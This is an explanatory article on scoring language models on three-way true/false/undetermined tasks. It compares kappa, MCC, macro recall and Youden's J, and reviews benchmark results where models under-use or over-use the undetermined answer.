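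The closed-world reader that scores 90.0% while getting every undetermined item wrong is a more extreme case. Its kappa is 0.82, however it divides those items between "true" and "false", and its MCC is between 0.83 and 0.84. Both are higher than Model B's. Grandini and colleagues reproduce a scale, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, where a kappa between 0.81 and 0.99 means near-perfect agreement.

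The chance correction isn't at fault. If the items are reweighted so that all classes have equal shares, Opitz shows that kappa becomes

(macro recall − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K),

which is 0.46 for Model A and 0.79 for Model B. MCC becomes 0.54 and 0.79. The original values are close together because subtracting chance leaves the class shares in place, and a large class still counts for more than a small one.

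Merging classes also distinguishes the models. If "true" and "false" become a single class, "definite", the test measures only whether the model recognizes that a question is open. Model A then has an MCC of 0.13, and Model B has an MCC of 0.74.

### MCC on yes/no questions

MCC is much better at detecting a model that never predicts one of the classes when there are only two classes. On a yes/no test, such a model gives the same answer to every item, so its answers carry no information about the items. When the classes are true, false and "undetermined", a model that never answers "undetermined" can still get a high MCC if it is good at telling true from false.

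The two-class case also has a simpler measure, Youden's J, or informedness, which is the recall of "yes" plus the recall of "no" minus 1. It equals 2 × macro recall − 1, the profit per coin in the betting example. Any policy that ignores the question has an expected J of zero. For s, the share of items whose gold label is "yes", and t, the share the model answers "yes", the formulas above give

MCC = J × √(s(1 − s) ÷ (t(1 − t))).

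MCC therefore equals J when the model's share of "yes" answers matches the share of "yes" gold labels. It is further from zero than J when the model's answers are more lopsided than the gold labels. If the model gives the same answer every time, J is 0 and the fraction has a zero denominator, so MCC is undefined. Grandini and colleagues nevertheless assign an MCC of 0 to such a model, which had 80% accuracy in their example.

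Thomas (2026), *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, used MCC as the main score on 40,886 true-or-false questions about 165 dynamical systems, which are mathematical models of how something changes over time. A typical question is whether a given system is chaotic. The correct answer is "true" for 49.5% of the questions. Thomas flagged a model as collapsed if its share of "true" answers differed from that figure by more than 10 percentage points. He also flagged models whose recall on "true" questions and recall on "false" questions differed by more than 0.3.

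| Model | Accuracy | Recall, true | Recall, false | Predicted share of "true" | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 42.5% | 0.601 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 60.2% | 0.32 | 0.88 | 21.6% | 0.240 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 56.2% | 0.228 |

LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small open model, got 60.2% right, about 10 points more than it would have by always answering "false". It did so by answering "false" nearly four times in five, and it missed two thirds of the true statements. Its answers correlated only weakly with the correct ones (MCC 0.240).

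But MCC alone doesn't identify the collapse. Mistral-7B, another small model, has almost the same MCC but doesn't favor one answer in this way. The predicted share and the recalls distinguish the two models, since both collapse flags apply to LLaMA and neither to Mistral. LLaMA's MCC is even slightly higher, although its J is lower. The macro recalls in the paper, 0.599 for LLaMA and 0.613 for Mistral, give J values of 0.20 and 0.23, but LLaMA's lopsided answers multiply its J by about 1.2. Opitz likewise finds that MCC favors models with uneven predicted shares.

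MCC depends on class balance, although Thomas describes it as invariant. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, a model recalls 68% of positive cases and 96% of negative ones. Its MCC is 0.667 when half the cases are positive and 0.540 when 5% are, while J stays at 0.64. This matters little for the overall scores on Thomas's questions, which are almost evenly balanced, but it matters when comparing MCC across benchmarks.

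A negative MCC means that answers were wrong more often than chance would predict. The larger LLaMA 3.3-70B scored −0.17 on 68 questions about the settings at which a system's behavior changes. Random answers to 68 questions produce MCC values with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a score this low could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to support Thomas's conclusion that the model had learned reliably wrong rules.

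### What makes a measure "macro"

Opitz found that authors justify very different measures, including macro F1 and MCC, with the same remark that their classes are imbalanced. To make the comparison more exact, he set out five properties that people might want from a macro measure:

- a correct answer never lowers the score, and an error never raises it;
- the score depends on which classes the right and wrong answers belong to;
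- the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class, where the mean may also be geometric or harmonic;
- changing the class shares, with each class's pattern of answers fixed, leaves the score unchanged;
- the best score that guessing can achieve has a known limit that depends only on the number of classes.

| Summary | Errors never help | Depends on class | Mean over classes | Unaffected by shares | Limit for guessing |
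|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geometric mean of recalls | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean of class F1 scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F1 of the averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa and MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

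Opitz treats the second property as the minimum requirement for a macro measure, so accuracy does not qualify. Weighted F1 barely qualifies, and he finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. The failures in the first column are uncommon but do occur. In one of his examples, adding errors to a confusion matrix raises MCC from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02.

These properties don't guarantee that a measure will expose a missing class, because none of them requires a low score when a model misses most of a class. Macro precision, for example, has four of the five and still ranks Model A above Model B. Macro recall and the geometric mean expose Model A because they are built from recalls.

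### Raising macro recall by overusing a rare answer

Baygin and colleagues list as a limitation of macro recall that, by definition, it treats all classes as equally important. The equal weights also create an incentive to favor the undetermined class. In the example with 1,000 items, an undetermined item counts 4.5 times as much as a definite one, so a model can lose four correct definite answers for each additional undetermined item it gets right and still raise its macro recall.

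To maximize macro recall, a model should pick the answer with the highest probability relative to its class share. When choosing between "true" and "undetermined", it should answer "undetermined" whenever that answer's probability exceeds 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%. It can therefore answer "undetermined" even when it assigns "true" more than four times the probability.

Suppose Model A switched 200 answers to "undetermined", 60 on undetermined items it had got wrong and 140 on definite items it had got right (70 true and 70 false). Macro recall would rise from 64.0% to 73.6%, while accuracy would fall from 85.7% to 77.7%. The mean of class F1 scores, which also accounts for precision, would rise too, to about 70%, so using it instead wouldn't remove the incentive to switch answers.

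In the pronoun contest, this trade-off differed between translation directions. From English to German, the team that entered two versions of its system gained 6.0 points of macro recall and lost 1.3 points of accuracy by training for macro recall. From German to English, it gained 1.3 points of macro recall and lost 5.2 points of accuracy. Ranking by macro recall would place the specially trained version above the other in both cases, although many users would reject the second trade.

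However, overusing an answer raises macro recall only if the model does better than chance at choosing where to use it. In the example, 30% of the switched items were undetermined, compared with 10% of the whole test. If Model A switched a random fifth of its answers instead, its expected macro recall would fall to 57.9%. If it switched all of them, its score would be one third. Guillou and colleagues chose macro recall as their official measure partly because any constant answer scores 1 ÷ K, however common its class is.

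A rise in macro recall from 64.0% to 73.6% therefore reflects real information about which questions are open, but it doesn't show the errors that came with using that information. The column totals show that after the 200 switches, Model A answers "undetermined" on 20.2% of the items, twice the class's actual share, and 69% of those answers are wrong.

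## Benchmarks where models rarely give the undetermined answer

Some real models rarely recognize undetermined items, like the invented Model A, which recognizes 2% of them. The clearest examples come from an audit of NormAd-ETI, a benchmark about everyday manners in 75 countries. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on the benchmark's 2,615 short stories. In each story a character does something, such as arriving ten minutes late, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "neither" when asked whether the action is socially acceptable.

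The gold label is "yes" for 943 stories, "no" for 875 and Neutral, the undetermined class, for 797 (30.5%). A model that never answers "neither" can therefore score at most 69.5%. Each Neutral item pairs a story with a rule of etiquette from a different group of cultures, so the rule has no bearing on what the character does.

Every story comes with three levels of context. The most detailed gives the specific rule, the second gives a country and an abstract value such as respect for the host's time, and the third gives only the country. The table shows averages over the seven models.

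| Context | Accuracy | Recall, yes | Recall, no | Recall, Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 78.4% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 47.0% |
| Country and value | 61.2% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 14.1% |
| Country only | 54.6% | 86.2% | 65.7% | 4.8% |

Accuracy falls by 23.8 points from the first row to the last. If each class's loss of recall is weighted by its share of the items, Neutral items account for about 13 of those points (a little over half), "no" items for 9 and "yes" items for 2. Most of the rest of the decline comes from models that judge bad manners acceptable once they are no longer given the rule.

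The individual results with only a country name are more extreme:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, yes | Recall, no | Recall, Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 92.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 96.5% | 62.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.7% | 93.8% | 62.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-4B | 49.5% | 94.0% | 42.5% | 4.6% |
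| Ministral-3B | 43.5% | 52.4% | 62.6% | 12.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, has the highest accuracy of the seven models but gets none of the 797 Neutral items right. It answers about 94% of the other items correctly, so its accuracy is only 4.2 points below the maximum possible for a model that gets every Neutral item wrong. Ministral-3B, the smallest model, has the lowest accuracy but almost the highest Neutral recall.

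### What the country prompt leaves out

Singh and colleagues warn against treating the zeros as simply a failure of the models. In one Neutral item, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The paired rule is about dressing neatly, which is irrelevant to greeting a host, so "neither" is the right answer for anyone who can see the rule. But the country-level prompt contains only the story and the word "Peru", so a reader who thinks Maria behaved well would naturally answer "yes".

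The country's name doesn't help either. Maria's story was written for Austria, and its pairing with Peru is incidental. In the corrected release that Singh and colleagues used, a Neutral story never appears with the country it was written for.

The team split the task into two questions. The first asked only whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the action. The second asked whether the action was acceptable, allowed only "yes" or "no", and covered only the 1,818 stories to which the rule applies. When the models were given a country name instead of a rule, Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on the first question and from 0.88 to 0.53 on the second. With only a country name, the models could therefore still judge acceptability well above chance, but they could barely tell when the country's norms were irrelevant.

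Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a J of 0.15 on the first question when given only a country name, so a small signal may remain. Nobody has measured how well people do with the same prompt, so it is unclear how many of the 797 Neutral items anyone could get right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' shortfall may still reflect missing cultural knowledge.

This defect can't explain the results at the rule level, where the prompt contains everything the gold label depends on. Neutral recall there ranges from 9.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 84.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, is the closest match to Model A. It recalls 95.9% of the "yes" items, 99.0% of the "no" items and 9.4% of the Neutral ones, for an accuracy of 70.6%. But when asked only whether the rule had any bearing on the action, the same model reached a J of 0.76, the third highest of the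 seven. It can usually tell that a rule is irrelevant, but it rarely answers "neither" for that reason.

### What happened when the options changed

The original prompt offers "neither" without explaining it. A model could take it to mean that the rule doesn't apply, or that the case is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues tried four other versions on the same stories and models:

- a vague clause telling the model to choose "neither" if the situation is not clearly a "yes" or a "no";
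- a definition of "neither", which at the rule level means that the rule does not apply to the action;
- definitions of all three answers;
- four options, each stating both whether the context is relevant and whether the action is acceptable.

In the next table, "definite" means the "yes" and "no" items together. The overall figures for the four new versions are approximate because they come from weighting the rounded class results by the class shares.

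| Prompt | Rule: Neutral recall | Rule: definite accuracy | Rule: overall | Country: Neutral recall | Country: definite accuracy | Country: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 78% | 5% | 76% | 55% |
| Vague clause | 66% | 89% | 82% | 19% | 68% | 53% |
| "Neither" defined | 80% | 79% | 79% | 17% | 70% | 54% |
| All three defined | 73% | 93% | 87% | 8% | 75% | 55% |
| Four options | 94% | 55% | 67% | 69% | 36% | 46% |

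Defining "neither" raised Neutral recall by 33 points at the rule level but lowered accuracy on definite items by 13 points. Because definite items are more than twice as common as Neutral ones, overall accuracy rose by only about one point. Defining all three answers worked better, raising Neutral recall by 26 points without lowering accuracy on definite items.

The vague clause is a control meant to separate the effect of defining "neither" from that of merely inviting it as an answer. It raised Neutral recall by 19 points at the rule level, more than half the gain from the definition. Part of the original failure therefore came from models avoiding "neither" unless the prompt invited it. When the prompt gave only a country name, the vague clause did slightly better than the definition, as one would expect when there is no rule for the definition to refer to.

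The four-option prompt produced the most misleading number. When models were given only a country name, it raised Neutral recall from 5% to 69%, but it also led them to call the context irrelevant for 59% of the "yes" and "no" items, only 10 points less often. At these rates, about 34% of the "irrelevant" answers were correct, barely more than the 30.5% expected from random selection.

On the separate question about relevance, some models also applied a different rule from the stated one. A rule about punctuality bears equally on a guest who arrives on time and one who arrives late, so a model should call it irrelevant equally often in both cases. At the rule level, the five small open models called the rule irrelevant 37.8 points more often, on average, when the action broke it. They partly used "does not apply" to express disapproval. Neither Gemini 3.8 Flash nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed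 a significant difference at that level.

### Uncertain evidence in medicine

MedEvidence has two undetermined answers, compared with one in NormAd-ETI, and models handle the two differently. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built the benchmark from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization whose volunteers combine the results of medical studies. Each of its 284 questions asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with that outcome under another. The model reads the studies behind the review, or their abstracts, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect.

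"Insufficient data" is correct if the reviewers stated that no study had enough data for an analysis. "Uncertain effect" is correct if they did the analysis but could not reach a conclusion. The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, scored 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models did best on "higher" and "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where all of them did poorly. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

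This ordering is evidence against a general reluctance to admit that a question is open, because answering "insufficient data" also admits this. The models that scored above 40% seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". Both answers fit a study that finds no clear effect, but "no difference" also requires evidence strong enough to show that the treatments are similar.

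One question compares daily coronavirus testing of pupils with ten days of isolation. The only study found no significant difference in infections with symptoms, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the margin of error was wide, but none of the 24 models gave that answer.

The opposite error also occurs. On a question about surgical drains, one study's results pointed in two directions and another study found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the data and found no difference overall. Again, no model answered correctly. The prompt lists the five answers without defining them, so a model has to guess how the reviewers distinguished them.

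Polzak and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told models to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence, but it still didn't define the five answers. Several of the strongest models did worse with it, and DeepSeek V3 lost nearly 20 points. Accuracy remained lower on questions with weaker evidence, which the team interprets as a lack of skepticism toward poor studies. The class mix may explain some of this, since questions with an undetermined answer tend to rest on weak evidence. Comparing accuracy at each level of evidence within a single class would separate the two explanations.

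### Deferring on patient records

In the third benchmark, the model must first find the evidence itself. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about individual patients. Each system was a language model with software for searching hospital records. A typical question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for evidence that remains medically ambiguous.

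Accuracy across the 16 systems ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Over-commitment, the share of indeterminate cases on which a system gave a definite verdict, ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%. Over-abstention, the share of definite cases on which a system gave an indeterminate verdict, ranged from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system had a higher over-commitment rate than over-abstention rate, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude from this that all 16 defer too little.

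That conclusion needs a qualification because the two rates have different denominators. The published percentages are all consistent with 150 indeterminate cases and 600 definite ones. If a system deferred on exactly 150 cases but got some of them wrong, it would make one unnecessary deferral for each necessary one it missed. Its over-commitment rate would still be four times its over-abstention rate, because there are four times as many definite cases. Any system with a ratio below four has more unnecessary deferrals than missed ones.

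| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Share of cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% | 52.0% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 17.3% |

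The last column is calculated on the assumption that every run returned a readable verdict. The correct share is 20%. For seven of the 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, unnecessary deferrals outnumber missed ones. These systems use the indeterminate verdicts about as often as they should, but frequently on the wrong cases, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash avoids "neither" when given only a country name.

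Precision ranged across systems from 46% to 67% for "missing data" verdicts and from 26% to 65% for "medically ambiguous" ones. Choosing the wrong kind of indeterminate verdict counts as an error in these figures. If the two kinds are treated as one class, the systems recognized at most 45% to 79% of the indeterminate cases, depending on the system. A system that never deferred could reach 80% accuracy, more than the best system achieved.

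The missed deferrals still matter to anyone relying on a verdict. One patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and the record contained no test of that fluid for infection. The correct verdict was "indeterminate" because nobody could confirm or rule out infection as the trigger for the patient's confusion. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%.

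Some of the measured errors may be due to incorrect labels. Each reference verdict was the majority verdict of three models with access to the full marking criteria, and two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested. Doctors who reviewed a sample agreed with the majority verdict in all 46 unanimous cases, but in only 18 of the 24 cases where one model gave a different verdict.

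The tested systems also worked from less information than the models that set the labels. In the kidney question, a "no" requires at least two blood measurements after the scan, and with fewer the verdict should be "missing data". The question includes instructions for choosing the baseline measurement but not the two-measurement requirement. A system that found one normal result and answered "no" may have applied a different but reasonable standard.

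### Which explanations have been tested

Missing definitions are the best-tested explanation, because Singh and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the stories and models the same. They found a clear effect when the prompt stated the rule. For MedEvidence, the same explanation is only plausible, since neither of its prompts defined the answers. One more run with the reviewers' labeling criteria in the prompt would test it.

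A second explanation is that undetermined items require a harder search. One proof is enough to establish that a statement is true, but a model can call it unknown only after ruling out both a proof and a disproof. An older benchmark, *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), offers some evidence. It contains puzzles about animals playing a board game, with equal numbers of statements that the facts and rules prove, disprove or leave unknown. In one puzzle, a frog builds a power plant if it has more money than a lion and a dog combined. The frog has $81 and the other two have $51 together, so the facts and rules prove that it builds one. If the frog had only $50, the answer would be "unknown".

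The puzzles also contain conflicting rules and rank them to determine which applies. A higher-ranked rule says that the frog does not build if something attacks the cat's fields. The solver can't prove any such attack, so it ignores that rule and applies the lower-ranked one. A model must treat an unproved condition as false when choosing between rules, but treat an unproved final statement as unknown. A model that treated both the same way would get some puzzles wrong.

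Kazemi and colleagues varied the difficulty of the puzzles directly. Models trained on the puzzles did reasonably well when one step of reasoning was enough, and much worse when they needed two or three. They also did slightly worse when most conflicts required showing that a higher-ranked rule's condition could not be proved, so establishing that something is missing was somewhat harder for these early models. But these comparisons use accuracy over all three labels, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the unknown items.

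The results from patient records fit this explanation less well. Kimi K2.7 Code consulted 90% of the record sources that a case required, the most of any system, and gave a definite verdict on 52.7% of the indeterminate cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted the least, 69%, and gave a definite verdict on only 21.3%. The systems differ in many other ways, and one that has looked at fewer records may be more inclined to report missing data. In the case of the untested fluid, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the absent test in its investigation but still answered "no", so its error came in choosing the verdict rather than in searching the records.

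Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. When Singh and colleagues asked two models to write a short rationale first, Neutral recall at the rule level rose by 12.9 points for Gemma-4B and fell by 9.0 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran each condition once, and Gemma's two runs used slightly different software.

The third explanation, that training rewards models for committing to an answer, remains a conjecture. Polzak and colleagues observe that models are reluctant to express uncertainty and cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made overconfidence worse, but they did not test that effect on MedEvidence. The gain from the vague clause in NormAd-ETI would be expected if models had learned to avoid noncommittal answers, but it would also occur if the original wording had not made clear what "neither" was for. Separating these possibilities would require training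 copies of one model with different rewards for abstaining and comparing their recall on each class, which none of the four teams did.

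## Benchmarks where models give the undetermined answer too often

On many logic puzzles, models answer "undetermined" when the premises do determine the answer. Their recall on the undetermined class can then be nearly perfect, because a model that answers "undetermined" whenever it fails to find a proof will get most undetermined items right.

### Near-perfect recall on JustLogic

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can label statements as true, false or uncertain using a paragraph of premises. In one puzzle, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that fertilizers contain phosphorus in either case, so "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true. A program builds each argument from one to seven inferences and fills it in with unrelated everyday sentences, so background knowledge is nearly useless. The prompt defines "uncertain"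 to mean that the premises neither support nor contradict the statement.

The six models below answered all 1,050 test puzzles. The correct answer is "true" for 32.8% of the puzzles, "false" for 32.3% and "uncertain" for 34.9%. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, true | Recall, false | Recall, uncertain | Predicted share, uncertain | Precision, uncertain |
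|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 43.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 45.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 35.0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 49% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly labels almost as many uncertain items as GPT-5.5, from 2026. Weighting its recall on each class by that class's share of the puzzles gives an overall accuracy of 8.3 + 10.6 + 32.9 = 51.8%, so nearly two thirds of its score comes from the uncertain class. It answers "uncertain" on 67.7% of all puzzles and does so correctly on 32.9% of all puzzles, so its precision for that class is 32.9 ÷ 67.7, or 49%. GPT-5.5's precision is 33.4 ÷ 43.0, or 78%.

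GPT-4o-mini answers "uncertain" on 53% of the items whose correct answer is true or false, and GPT-5.5 does so on 15%. This error makes up about 86% of GPT-5.5's mistakes, and the model almost never confuses true with false. Wrong gold labels can't explain many of these errors, since a program that checked all 7,000 JustLogic puzzles by truth table agreed with 99.6% of the labels.

Chen and colleagues also paired each statement with the premises of a different puzzle, which should make "uncertain" the correct answer every time. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" all 1,050 times. This is a perfect score, but a model that always answers "uncertain" regardless of the premises would get it too.

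Four other models answered fewer puzzles. DeepSeek R1, o1-mini and a small Qwen model answered 350 each, and OpenAI's o1 answered 70. The percentages for o1 correspond to 17 of 27 true items, 14 of 22 false items and 20 of 21 uncertain ones. One more error would have lowered its recall on the uncertain class from 95.2% to 90.5%.

### Reading recall, precision and predicted share together

Three of the figures in the table are linked by a simple formula:

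precision = class share × recall ÷ predicted share.

When a model predicts a class more often than it occurs, its precision on that class is at most the class's share of the items divided by its share of the predictions. GPT-4o-mini gave the uncertain answer on 67.7% of items, but only 34.9% were uncertain. Even if it had found every uncertain item, its precision on that class would have been 34.9 ÷ 67.7, or 52%.

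Llama3-8B answers "uncertain" on 35.0% of the puzzles, which is almost exactly the correct share, but only because its errors offset each other. It labels 17% of the definite items "uncertain" and misses 32% of the items that are uncertain. Judged only on the predicted share, it would rank above GPT-5.5.

Llama3-8B has by far the lowest recall on uncertain items, but it is better than GPT-4o-mini at distinguishing uncertain items from definite ones. Its Youden's J for that distinction is 0.50, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5.5. Llama3-8B's main weakness is that it gives the wrong definite answer on about 30% of the definite items.

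A model that often gives the undetermined answer can still be unreliable when it gives a definite one. GPT-4o-mini's "true" and "false" answers are right 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 gives definite answers much more often, and they are right 97% of the time.

Comparing error counts across classes also requires the number of items in each class. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) sorts the errors on five logic benchmarks and finds that 64.4% are definite items labeled "unknown", while 24.5% are undetermined items given a definite label. The first kind of error is 2.6 times as common, but if a test has twice as many definite items as undetermined ones, its rate among definite items is only 1.3 times the rate of the second kind among undetermined items.

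### What it costs to make models commit

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, tried to reduce unnecessary "unknown" answers. They used 204 items from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, and gave the models the premises and statements as logical formulas. When the models were asked once per item and wrote out no reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" on 41.5% of the items whose correct answer was true or false, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 72.6%.

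Their method uses the fact that a statement and its negation must have matching labels. If one is true, the other is false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. It works as follows:

- The model labels the statement and its negation separately. If one label is "true" and the other "false", the method accepts them.
- If either label is "unknown", the model reconsiders it and must name the missing fact if it keeps that label. A definite label on one side then settles the other.
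- If both are still unknown, the model answers two yes/no questions, one on whether the premises imply the statement and one on whether they imply its negation. One "yes" and one "no" give a definite label, and any other combination leaves the item unknown.
- If both labels are definite but contradict each other, a further prompt asks the model to choose.

Coverage is the fraction of items that receive a definite answer, and answered accuracy is the fraction of those answers that are correct. The precision column below is again calculated, using the 69 undetermined and 135 definite items that the published percentages imply.

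| Model and method | Accuracy | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Undetermined items given a definite answer | Recall, unknown | Precision, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one call | 63.7% | 42.6% | 79.3% | 8 | 88.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, new method | 68.1% | 46.1% | 83.0% | 8 | 88.4% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 42.2% | 24.5% | 60.0% | 13 | 81.2% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, new method | 49.0% | 41.2% | 61.9% | 21 | 69.6% | 40% |

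GPT-5.2 improved without losing any recall on the undetermined class. Claude labeled 22 more definite items correctly but wrongly gave definite answers to 8 more undetermined ones, a net gain of 14 items, or 6.8 points of accuracy. Its recall on the undetermined class fell by 11.6 points. This is an improvement for someone who cares equally about both kinds of item, but it might not be for someone who relies on the model to flag open questions.

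Both models still answered "unknown" too often after the change. Claude's precision on that label was 36% before the change, barely above the 33.8% expected from assigning it at random, and the 40% afterwards isn't much better.

Huang and colleagues caution that the ban on written reasoning may have made Claude unusually hesitant, so these figures don't represent its best performance on FOLIO. The method averaged between four and five calls per item, and they did not compare it with asking the original question that many times, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

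### "Unknown" as an answer and as giving up

An "unknown" answer can mean that the premises leave the question open or that the model could not work it out. The gold label "unknown" has only the first meaning, but a confusion matrix counts both kinds of answer the same way. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two meanings in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, first released as WakenLLM.

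One test used 500 items from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a set of computer-generated deduction puzzles. Half were true and half false, so "unknown" was never correct. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, first chose between "true" and "false" and then received the same items with a third option for undetermined cases. They chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 23.2%.

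That drop overstates the damage. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so if the models had been guessing on every item they later called unknown, abstaining would still have lowered their scores by about 17 points.

The more direct test repeated those items without the "unknown" option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If each answer was either known or a coin flip, the models could have solved about 32% of the problems they had unnecessarily answered "unknown", because 0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66. Ling and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, but the follow-up prompt also told the models to pay more attention and that the question could be reasoned out, so some of the improvement may come from a second, better attempt.

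A right answer on the second attempt doesn't always show that the model found the proof. In one FOLIO item, the statement to judge is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The premises imply that he is a wage earner and therefore human, and that he is either a human or a phone but not both, so the statement is false. GPT-5.4-nano first answered "uncertain", on the sole ground that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone. When that option was removed, it answered "false". A model that treats every unproven statement as false would also give that answer, and would score above 50% if most of the abandoned items were false. Splitting the recovered items by gold label would test whether this explains the recoveries.

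When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether the question behind an undetermined answer had been too difficult or was objectively unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had an answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues built the benchmark in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, which has more than 3,500 questions, around this distinction because an ambiguous question needs clarification from the user, while a model that has reached its limits may need an outside tool.

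The models did choose "unknown" more often when it was correct. They chose it 85.1% of the time on 600 further items whose gold label was undetermined, compared with 34.5% on definite items. But at these rates, only about 55% of their "unknown" answers would be correct on a test with three equally common classes. The exact figures may not carry over to the public versions of the models, since Ling and colleagues used a partner company's own installation, which they report performed very differently.

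### What decides the direction of the error

Difficulty is one reason models answer "unknown" too often. A model that fails to find a proof can't tell whether none exists or it missed one. If it answers "unknown" in both cases, it will have high recall on undetermined items but make many errors on definite ones. In the FLD puzzles, models chose "unknown" more often as the number of proof steps grew (a correlation of 0.32). On JustLogic, o1 answered "uncertain" on nine of the ten largest puzzles. Difficulty doesn't explain all of these answers, though, since models could choose "unknown" on more than 20% of FLD items that needed only one to three steps.

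Differences in content could explain why models avoided "neither" in NormAd-ETI but gave the undetermined answer too often in JustLogic. Almost every NormAd-ETI story suggests a definite answer. JustLogic's premises about relics and fertilizers don't, so a model that loses track of the argument has no plausible "true" or "false" to choose. Nobody has tested this explanation by putting familiar and unfamiliar content into the same logical structure and comparing the class recalls.

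JustLogic's uncertain statements come from outside the argument, so a model can identify most of them by checking whether their words appear in the premises. That helps explain why nine of the ten models recall more than 90% of them. It doesn't explain the models' low precision on this class, because the content of a true or false statement always appears in the premises, and a model relying on this cue would rarely label such a statement uncertain.

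Training can also make models give the undetermined answer too often. Ling and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smaller sizes, tuning raised accuracy but also made the models answer "unknown" on more items that had a definite answer. In the two larger sizes, the difference nearly disappeared. This is evidence against a general claim that instruction tuning makes models commit to an answer, although it comes from logic puzzles and one family of models.

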